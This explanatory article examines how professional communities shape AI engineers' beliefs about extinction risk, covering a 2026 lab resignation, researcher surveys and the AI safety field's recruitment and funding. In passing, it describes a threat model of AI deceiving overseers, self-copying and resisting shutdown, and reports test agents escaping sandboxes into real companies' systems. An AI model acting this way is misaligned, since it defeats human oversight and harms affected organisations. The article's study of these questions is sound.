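# How engineers' beliefs about advanced AI risk are shaped by their professional communities

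## What are AI engineers afraid of, and which communities do they belong to?

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say the technology could kill humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. Many other AI researchers disagree. The two groups argue about evidence, but they also learn from different people, work for different employers and see different things day to day. Their disagreement may stem partly from these differences between their professional communities.

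AI engineers' fears became a public question in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI and Google DeepMind are others). Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes his remark that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic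 did not yet have a plan for keeping a vastly more capable AI on the right course.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the labs' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, but, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon also thought that staff at OpenAI, his other employer, had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well and raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. If he is right, staff at two companies doing nearly the same work have noticeably different attitudes to it. However, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his comparison rests on limited experience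 of its staff.

Paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the posts by 13 September, against about 6 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. That same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing everyone. In a poll that Jain (2026) described three months earlier in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, about a quarter of US voters already thought AI extinction likely. But many people could not believe that those building AI thought so too and kept building it.

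Four explanations circulated at once.

One explanation was publicity. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only large firms could afford to follow. The timing made this theory more plausible, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and the *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive story on Coxon ready 18 minutes before his first post. But an arranged news story shows only that he wanted to be heard. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how accusing the company of recklessness would make that stake more valuable. The listing did not obviously benefit either, since David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science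 advisers, responded by demanding that it wait for an investigation.

Others explained these beliefs in religious terms. Cal Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, guessed in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that a "technological salvation ideology" (a phrase he borrows from the writer Adam Becker) drives the leaders of these companies and many of their employees, who expect a digital deity that will either heal the world or destroy it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a milder claim in the newsletter Interconnects. He thinks that Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, agree with him. He also thinks that people at the labs, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. He bases this on his own conversations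 and on his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic, who have the same impression. This testimony has some value, but it is also a belief that one group of friends shares about another group.

*They really do think AI might kill everyone*, a blog post by Goedecke, argues that AI researchers who express this fear are sincere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing inspired much of the modern worry, was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed to profit from it. Some object that a sincere believer would stop working on AI. Goedecke answers that many of these researchers expect someone to build such a dangerous AI anyway, think that whoever builds it first will decide what happens next, and hope that a well-made one could save humanity. Readers may find this reasoning weak, or suspiciously convenient because it lets the researchers keep good jobs, and still accept that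 they believe it.

The last explanation was that the engineers are right, or at least better placed than anyone else to judge. VandeHei and Allen lean this way, arguing that it would be reckless to ignore lab staff, who see models that the public has not seen.

These four theories address more than one question. According to the publicity theory, the speakers don't believe what they say, but the record is fairly strong evidence against this, at least for researchers such as Coxon and Hubinger. The cult theory and the sound-judgement theory both treat the belief as sincere, but they differ on where it came from and whether its origin gives anyone else a reason to share it.

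### The feared sequence

Coxon and Hubinger were not describing today's chatbots. In a follow-up that NDTV quotes, Hubinger said he thinks the risk from present models is low. He fears a chain of events that runs roughly as follows.

1. AI becomes more capable. Engineers track this largely through benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allow them to compare one model with another. The milestone they talk about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Beyond it lies superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
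2. AI improves AI. Once models can do the research that produces more capable models, each generation helps to build the next. This is recursive self-improvement, and the worry is that it would run faster than people could follow.
3. Nobody can control the result. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that current methods can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. The plan, so far as one exists, is for each generation of AI to help align its successor. If that fails, a system with other aims could deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist attempts to shut it down.
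4. Catastrophe follows. Goedecke ranks an engineered pathogen as the most plausible means and nuclear war next. The term existential risk covers human extinction and also a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future, which people might survive.

People could also deliberately use powerful AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure. This could happen without AI improving itself or turning against people, and many researchers who doubt the chain above take this risk seriously.

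The doubters object to different steps of the argument. Newport objects to the first. The systems at issue are mostly agents, ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action, carry it out and feed back the result. He does not believe that such a loop can become superintelligent, and in his follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says outright that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. Lambert objects to the second step. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but he thinks the argument for runaway improvement ignores human bottlenecks in building models and allocating computing power. He also thinks that models with superhuman skill in mathematics and programming still lack intuition and creativity. Marcus objects to the last step. He regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks, but extinction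 as unrealistic.

Marks, Newport and Lambert read about the same incidents in the summer of 2026 and drew different conclusions. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environments and into the computer systems of real companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Marks cites the break-outs as proof that developers cannot make AIs behave. Newport blames the set-up, saying the companies gave the agents hacking tools, removed the safeguards and left them running unsupervised for long periods, all of which they could stop doing tomorrow. Lambert saw agents pursuing the task they were given, with skills nobody knew they had.

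Those who accept the chain often state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Hubinger was unusual in specifying both an outcome and a deadline. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give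 a one-in-ten chance of disaster. This difference in usage explains some of September's shock, but a person who meant "I have no idea, and it could be very bad" would still be saying something alarming.

### Four groups under one name

"AI engineers" is a loose phrase. Goedecke says he treats "AI researcher", "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" as near-synonyms for someone who thinks AI might kill everyone. This is harmless in a blog post about sincerity, but anyone asking which communities hold that belief must define the communities independently of it. We need to distinguish at least four groups.

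Frontier-lab staff work for the companies that train the leading models. Most of them do not work on safety, and neither did Coxon. In July 2026, roughly 1,400 employees of these companies signed an open letter asking the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that unease extends well beyond a few safety teams, but people can want a slower pace without expecting extinction.

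AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some, like Hubinger and Marks, work inside labs, while others work in universities, charities and government. Paul Christiano has led alignment research at OpenAI and safety work at a US government centre, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation the week Coxon resigned. Careers like his make it hard to count the groups separately. People also often enter AI safety because they are worried about AI, so safety researchers can be expected to be more worried than other engineers.

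Academic machine-learning researchers study the methods behind these systems, usually at universities, and publish their findings. They may know the mathematics as well as anyone at a lab, but they normally work with models the labs have already released or with smaller models of their own.

By far the largest group is software engineers who use AI tools but do not train them. Newport puts the number who write and debug code with AI agents every day in the millions. They know first-hand what the tools do well and where they fail. YouGov found that Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were about as likely as Americans in general to fear that technology would end the human race. The question covered any technology, and the industry employs many people who are not engineers, so the result only weakly suggests that working near computers is not enough to produce the fear.

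People in any of the four jobs above may also belong to either or both of two other communities, the Rationalists and effective altruism. The Rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the internet forum LessWrong, where members try to reason more accurately and have discussed dangerous AI for many years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It is a major funder of AI safety work, and Vox Media describes Anthropic's outlook as heavily informed by it.

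### Selection, influence and common exposure

Suppose nearly every member of a cycling club thinks a certain road junction is dangerous, while most people in the town think it is fine. The club may attract people who already worried about traffic (selection). New members may arrive without an opinion and pick one up from the others (influence). Or the members may all ride through the junction every Sunday and have seen cars cut across it (common exposure), in which case the shared evidence would lead them to agree even if they never spoke.

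All three have a plausible counterpart in the AI world. Goedecke recalls reading *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay well known among Rationalists, as a young adult and wanting to get into AI; if many lab employees have a similar story, they were worried before they took the job. Lambert's "religious energy" is a claim about influence. The best support for common exposure is lab employees' early access. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and see early training data on future models months ahead.

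Telling the three explanations apart takes more than a survey of who believes what. If selection explains the difference, future lab employees were already more worried than their classmates before they were hired. To check this, a researcher would have to question people early and follow them, including those who applied and did not get in. If influence explains it, a newcomer's opinion drifts towards the opinions of the particular people nearby, even when everyone has the same information. The cleanest test would be at a company that seated recruits by chance, some with anxious colleagues and others with relaxed ones, and gave them all the same models to work on. Any gap that then opened up between the two groups' opinions would be hard to attribute to anything but their colleagues.

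If common exposure explains why people in a lab share beliefs, the same evidence should change other people's minds too, whoever their friends are. Sceptical academics with early access to an unreleased model should shift towards the lab's view, and the gap between insiders and everyone else should narrow once the model is public. Seeing a model weeks or months early cannot by itself explain a disagreement that lasts for years. Daily work with the models might, if it teaches people something that reading about them or using them occasionally does not.

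None of the three shows whether the junction is dangerous. A rider who warns a friend about a broken drain cover is influencing the friend and also passing on a fact. Exposure can mislead, because cyclists remember the near miss and forget the hundred uneventful crossings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes a related point about the public reaction to Coxon. It draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

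Computer scientists who are sceptical of advanced AI risk also chose their careers, talk mostly to one another and see some kinds of evidence more than others, so any test a researcher applies to worried engineers has to apply to them too. A single poll can't show why members of a community worry more than outsiders. People who were already worried may have joined it, members may have influenced one another, or they may have seen the same evidence, and all three explanations predict the same poll result.

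## How common is the fear, and does it differ from one community to another?

Coxon's fear looks rare in one survey of AI researchers and ordinary in another, but both results can be accurate because the researchers were asked different questions. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. A year earlier, another team asked thousands of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and at least half put the chance at 5% or more.

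### The greatest worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues drew the UCL sample from researchers who wrote 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed about 99,500 of these researchers at random and received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. The respondents worked in at least 92 countries, 77% of them in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. Three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

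Most respondents (3,718) answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 125people, which was less than hype (5.1%). Every share was small because there were so many categories, and malicious use was only about three times as common an answer as existential risk.

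The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Four other categories contain answers that a different reader might have counted as fear of an existential catastrophe.

| Category | Share of answers | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | A rogue AI takes over and humans die out |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People hand AI high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves their interests |
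| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI is the most interesting worry |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually lose power as AI grows more capable and general |

The five rows add up to 12%, but the true share must be lower if any answer was placed in two of them. Answers were often placed in more than one category, as the percentages for all the categories total about 137%. Some answers in the five rows also express no fear of catastrophe. But 3.4% is probably too low, because the disempowerment example describes the kind of permanent loss of control that "existential risk" normally covers. Even at 12%, existential risk would be the main worry of a small minority.

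The researchers were more sharply divided about AGI. About half (51%) agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral, though the team did not define the term. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the main worry for 2% and 10% respectively. It makes sense that people who doubt AGI is coming rarely worry about existential risk from it. But some people who expect AGI seem impatient rather than afraid, since the researchers who considered it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

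Differences between firms and universities were modest. Researchers in firms worried more often about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none mentioned the environment. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. O'Donovan and colleagues report no gap between the sectors on existential risk, which suggests that a job in the technology industry is not enough to make people fear extinction.

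All these answers predate the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding. Academic interests have shifted since then. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. The UCL question might get a different distribution of answers today.

### The probability of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has instead asked for probabilities. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still "coming soon" when Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in late 2025, so the latest published results are from the October 2023 survey, which is old by the standards of this field.

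For that wave, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team wrote to around 20,000 people. These were all the authors it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. It paid respondents $50 and heard back from 2,778. Each was randomly assigned one of three questions:

- How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"?
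- How likely are they to do so within the next 100 years?
- How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI to cause that outcome?

The median answer was 5% to each of the first two questions and 10% to the question about control. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the catastrophe, so it cannot be likelier than the catastrophe from all causes. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. A few extra words doubled the median, perhaps because mentioning a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

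Changing the format of the question can matter far more. The FAQ discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave people examples of very small risks before asking about extinction, such as that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once and that nobody knows which format brings out people's real opinion. Grace also points out that a respondent who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good argument against the idea that 5% is a tiny probability rounded up, but a weaker one against the possibility that "5%" is a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", much as some lab employees use 10%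 to express deep uncertainty.

Past surveys give some support to this reading. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", the median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over that period language models went from a research curiosity to a mass product, and ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The median may have stayed the same because respondents were giving a stock answer to a question that few people have worked through, though they may also have judged that none of these developments affected the danger.

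The median also doesn't show how much the estimates varied. Severin Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents in the AI Impacts data gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. Hubinger's figure was a good deal more alarming because it covered only the next decade, but double-digit estimates were common among published researchers well before September 2026.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

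In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), complains that many of the survey's questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Respondents to some questions had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions.

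His objection matters for any question that makes the assumption. A sceptic might think that such a machine will probably never exist but would be dangerous if it did, and their answer would then overstate how worried they are. But the three questions listed above don't make that assumption, and their medians were just as high.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers to forecast treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Grace concedes that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that even rough guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The second is that governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide how fast a technology should develop, so they may as well hear the guesses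 of people who know something about it. The first reason is stronger because it requires only that the respondents are sincere.

AI Impacts has good evidence against another of its critics' suspicions, that worried researchers were more likely than unworried ones to answer the survey. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest of theirs, which roughly limits how many safety researchers the sample could include. Among respondents who had thought about those impacts "a little" or "very little", the median answer was 5%, the same as for everyone else.

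This last result shows that committed worriers did not produce the 5% median. But people who could barely remember considering the subject gave the same number as people who had thought about it, so the median is poor evidence of a considered judgement.

Some people decline to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents. If they do, and if all of these people would have answered zero while the other non-respondents resemble those who took part, the median for the whole population would fall at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5% according to the FAQ. The median would drop to almost zero only if a far larger share of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions.

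Each team has also questioned how the other recruited its respondents. Grace contrasts a 4% response rate for the UCL survey with 15% for AI Impacts, while O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6%. The two UCL rates are defined differently. About 7.6% of the people UCL emailed started the questionnaire, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% remained after the team removed unusable responses. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the last one. AI Impacts had a higher response rate on any definition, probably in part because it paid people, but in both surveys the opinions of more than four-fifths of the researchers approached are unknown.

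O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. This addresses the idea that funders bought the result, but people who care about extinction still tend to write surveys about extinction. The same concern applies to the UCL team, whose members argue that AI safety research has put speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones. Tech Brew (2025) quotes their complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out other researchers. The team chose an open question that allowed one worry and never mentioned extinction. Each team may have acted in good faith and still picked a question likely to show what it already thought important.

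### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-scale catastrophe this century and a 95% chance that it fills the next few elections with convincing fakes. If a questionnaire allows only one worry, this person may well write "misinformation", because it is likelier and closer, and they may know how to reduce it. They would then be among the 97% in the UCL data who did not name existential risk, even though their 5% estimate is exactly the median in the AI Impacts data.

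Someone can really believe there is a 5% chance of everyone dying, without thinking about it every day, and still put misinformation first. People do not worry about risks in proportion to the expected number of deaths. Plenty of middle-aged smokers would accept that they run a serious risk of dying from the habit and still say that money worries them most.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's summary for a general audience, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The subtitle goes too far, because the answers show only that few researchers put the existential threat first, and a person can be concerned about a danger without ranking it above all others. The summary is more careful when it presents the answers as a guide to what researchers currently see as risky and does not claim that they predict anything.

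A headline that reports the AI Impacts result as researchers' "risk of extinction" exaggerates in the opposite direction, because the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which everyone survives. Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, and some respondents wrote in other catastrophes. Estimates for less severe harm can be much higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

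### Safety researchers and everyone else

Neither large survey was designed to compare the worried communities with the rest of the field. Field attempted this comparison on a small scale in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), with 111 respondents from 1,090 invitations. Most were academics, many of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Others worked in industry, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with AGI defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

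| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

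Field found that opinions clustered into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to reject these claims and expect AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Yet the three professions differ only slightly on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. They disagree much more about whether humans could still switch an AI off, and about whether today's methods lead to AGI.

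The professional gap is large, but it is based on very few people's answers. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample of 111, or about ten people, and every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field belonged, so their answers may reflect an outlook shared by one cohort of fellows and tell us little about safety researchers elsewhere. The industry averages are hardly more reliable, since they appear to come from only 14 people.

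Results from the whole sample also support the finding that a single researcher can hold beliefs from both camps. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real and the publicity excessive could sensibly hold both views, but a count of believers and sceptics would not show this overlap.

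Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final aims. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. That conflicts with the detailed results, in which 63% had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. By either figure, many accomplished researchers were unfamiliar with a central argument for the danger, and the least familiar were also the least concerned.

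Field concludes that safety advocates should explain the basic concepts better. This assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry. It may, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and a researcher who thinks AGI is far off has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Each group was most familiar with the material its own work requires, and safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning ideas.

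A stronger sign of a gap between communities comes from a questionnaire that leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered in February 2026, before a meeting on existential security. The 59 who allowed their answers to be published gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the AI Impacts median for a similar outcome over a similar period. The comparison is rough because more than two years of rapid progress separate the surveys, and because such a meeting mostly invites people who are already concerned. Still, only a large shift among ordinary researchers would close a gap of that size.

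### Researchers and the public

AI researchers are generally more hopeful than the public, and the surveys suggest this is mostly because they see greater benefits. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. But when picking harms from a list, both groups chose the same three most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

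Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found a similar pattern with a different method. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical technique to group people by their overall pattern of answers. The largest group of scientists, at 40.9%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts also found them more optimistic than the public, although both groups wanted more regulation.

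These comparisons don't measure how many scientists expect a catastrophe, since "high risks" could mean job losses or fraud. But they suggest that one community can be both more optimistic and more concerned about AI than another.

### Frontier-lab staff are mostly missing

September's warnings came from people inside frontier labs, whom these surveys hardly reach. The UCL and AI Impacts teams found their respondents through published papers, so a lab employee who doesn't publish would not appear on either list. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that corporate secrecy is likely to make such people harder to hear from.

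Frontier-lab employees who do appear in surveys are grouped with other industry employees. "Industry" can include Anthropic, a bank's fraud-detection team and a maker of warehouse robots. AI Impacts found that industry and academic respondents both gave medians of at least 5%, which is useful evidence about company researchers in general but almost no evidence about the few companies at the frontier. Small samples also make differences hard to detect. Suppose that 100 of the people who answered UCL's open question had worked at frontier labs. At the overall rate, three or four of them would have named existential risk. Seven would be about double that rate, but chance could easily explain the difference.

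The available evidence about lab staff does not directly measure how common the fear is. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Anthropic's employees in which 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults, but this is a belief about capability. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter from lab employees, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun our ability to understand or control it. This is closer to the feared sequence, though the letter does not mention extinction. The signatories were also self-selected, and colleagues who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never opened the email, so the letter cannot show what proportion of lab employees are uneasy.

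Support for slowing down also seems to have become widespread outside the labs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show a rise from UCL's 3%, because these researchers, like the letter's signatories, may have had reasons other than extinction, such as unemployment or cyberattacks. The survey's sampling and wording also need the same scrutiny as those of the older surveys. Finding out whether lab staff are more afraid than academics would require asking random samples of both the same anonymous question about extinction in the same month.

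## How do friends, forums and colleagues pass the belief on?

Safety researchers in Field's survey were far more worried about catastrophe than academics or industry researchers, but a questionnaire can't show how they became so worried. The fullest sociological account of how the belief spreads is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. It opens with an imagined computer science student at an American university who cares about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence* and finds online forums that debate how AI will shape humanity's future. These discussions persuade her to work on the risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety research on the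 same forums in her spare time. One community has given her reading material and discussion partners and led her to her career, without anyone pressuring her.

Ahmed and colleagues call that community an epistemic community. The term usually means a network of experts with recognised competence in some field and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies it in this sense to AI researchers in general. Ahmed's team uses it for a narrower group, people who share both a set of values and a set of methods for producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, the team argues that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other. People who join because they fear the danger go on to write forecasts and papers about it, which bring in more people. The term is not an insult,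 since academic machine-learning researchers also have shared values and methods, including public benchmarks and peer review.

The team's qualitative study traced the history of three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and then examined four settings where people learn and use them: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls it an ethnography and uses it to describe close-knit networks that share a jargon and rely heavily on trust. A study like this can show how a belief could pass from one person to another, but not how many people changed their minds, because it does not compare newcomers' opinions before and after they joined. The team also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so readers can't tell which of these habits are peculiar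 to AI safety. Ahmed's own circle would make an interesting comparison, since she had earlier worked at the AI Now Institute, which is better known for criticising the AI industry's present-day harms.

### Where a newcomer meets the belief

Many students first hear the case for worry in person. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their career plans. Others come across the movement later. BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* profiles Ryan Kidd, an Australian quantum physicist who discovered effective altruism during his doctorate, changed careers and moved to Berkeley. He now helps to run MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors.

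A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed how often its career stories depended on a personal connection or someone's direct encouragement, frequently at a workshop. This is the best evidence here for influence, but the stories come from people who stayed in the field. They leave out students who came to an event and never returned.

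Members also have an unusual reason to recruit. *Now what*, a LessWrong post about building up the field, describes what it jokingly calls a "pyramid scheme argument", that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The author adds that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research.

The main reward on the forums is standing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* explains that a writer who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in alignment is not enough. A careful sceptic could meet this standard, but few would bother to write at length about a problem they consider remote for readers who consider it urgent.

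Newcomers can pick up dates and probabilities from forecasts. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) compares three forecasts for the first human-level AI. The median was 2047 in an AI Impacts survey of published researchers, 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2032 on Manifold, a prediction market. Many Rationalists and effective altruists use Metaculus and Manifold, so a student who learns about AI from these sites may start with a date about 15 years earlier than one who learns about it from the survey. The questions were worded differently, which may explain part of the gap, and the earlier dates are not necessarily less accurate.

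Forecasters usually improve by finding out that they were wrong. Someone who predicts next month's benchmark scores will soon have a record that others can check. A p(doom) of 30% can't be corrected this way, because if the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if it doesn't, the forecast could still have been reasonable. Until then, the only feedback is what other people think of the number. A community that admires people for stating their p(doom) will encourage more people to do so, but it has no good way to reward accuracy.

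The rewards in safety research are fellowships, grants and jobs. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the magazine Transformer puts its admission rate close to Harvard's. Much of the money comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the magazine's criticism of this circle more credible. Donors who fear a catastrophe will fund research on preventing one, so an applicant who thinks the danger is negligible has little to propose.

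Money and mentors also steer people towards particular topics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts inside a neural network do, became very popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in a 2024 paper that the field appeals to academics because there is free pizza, students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

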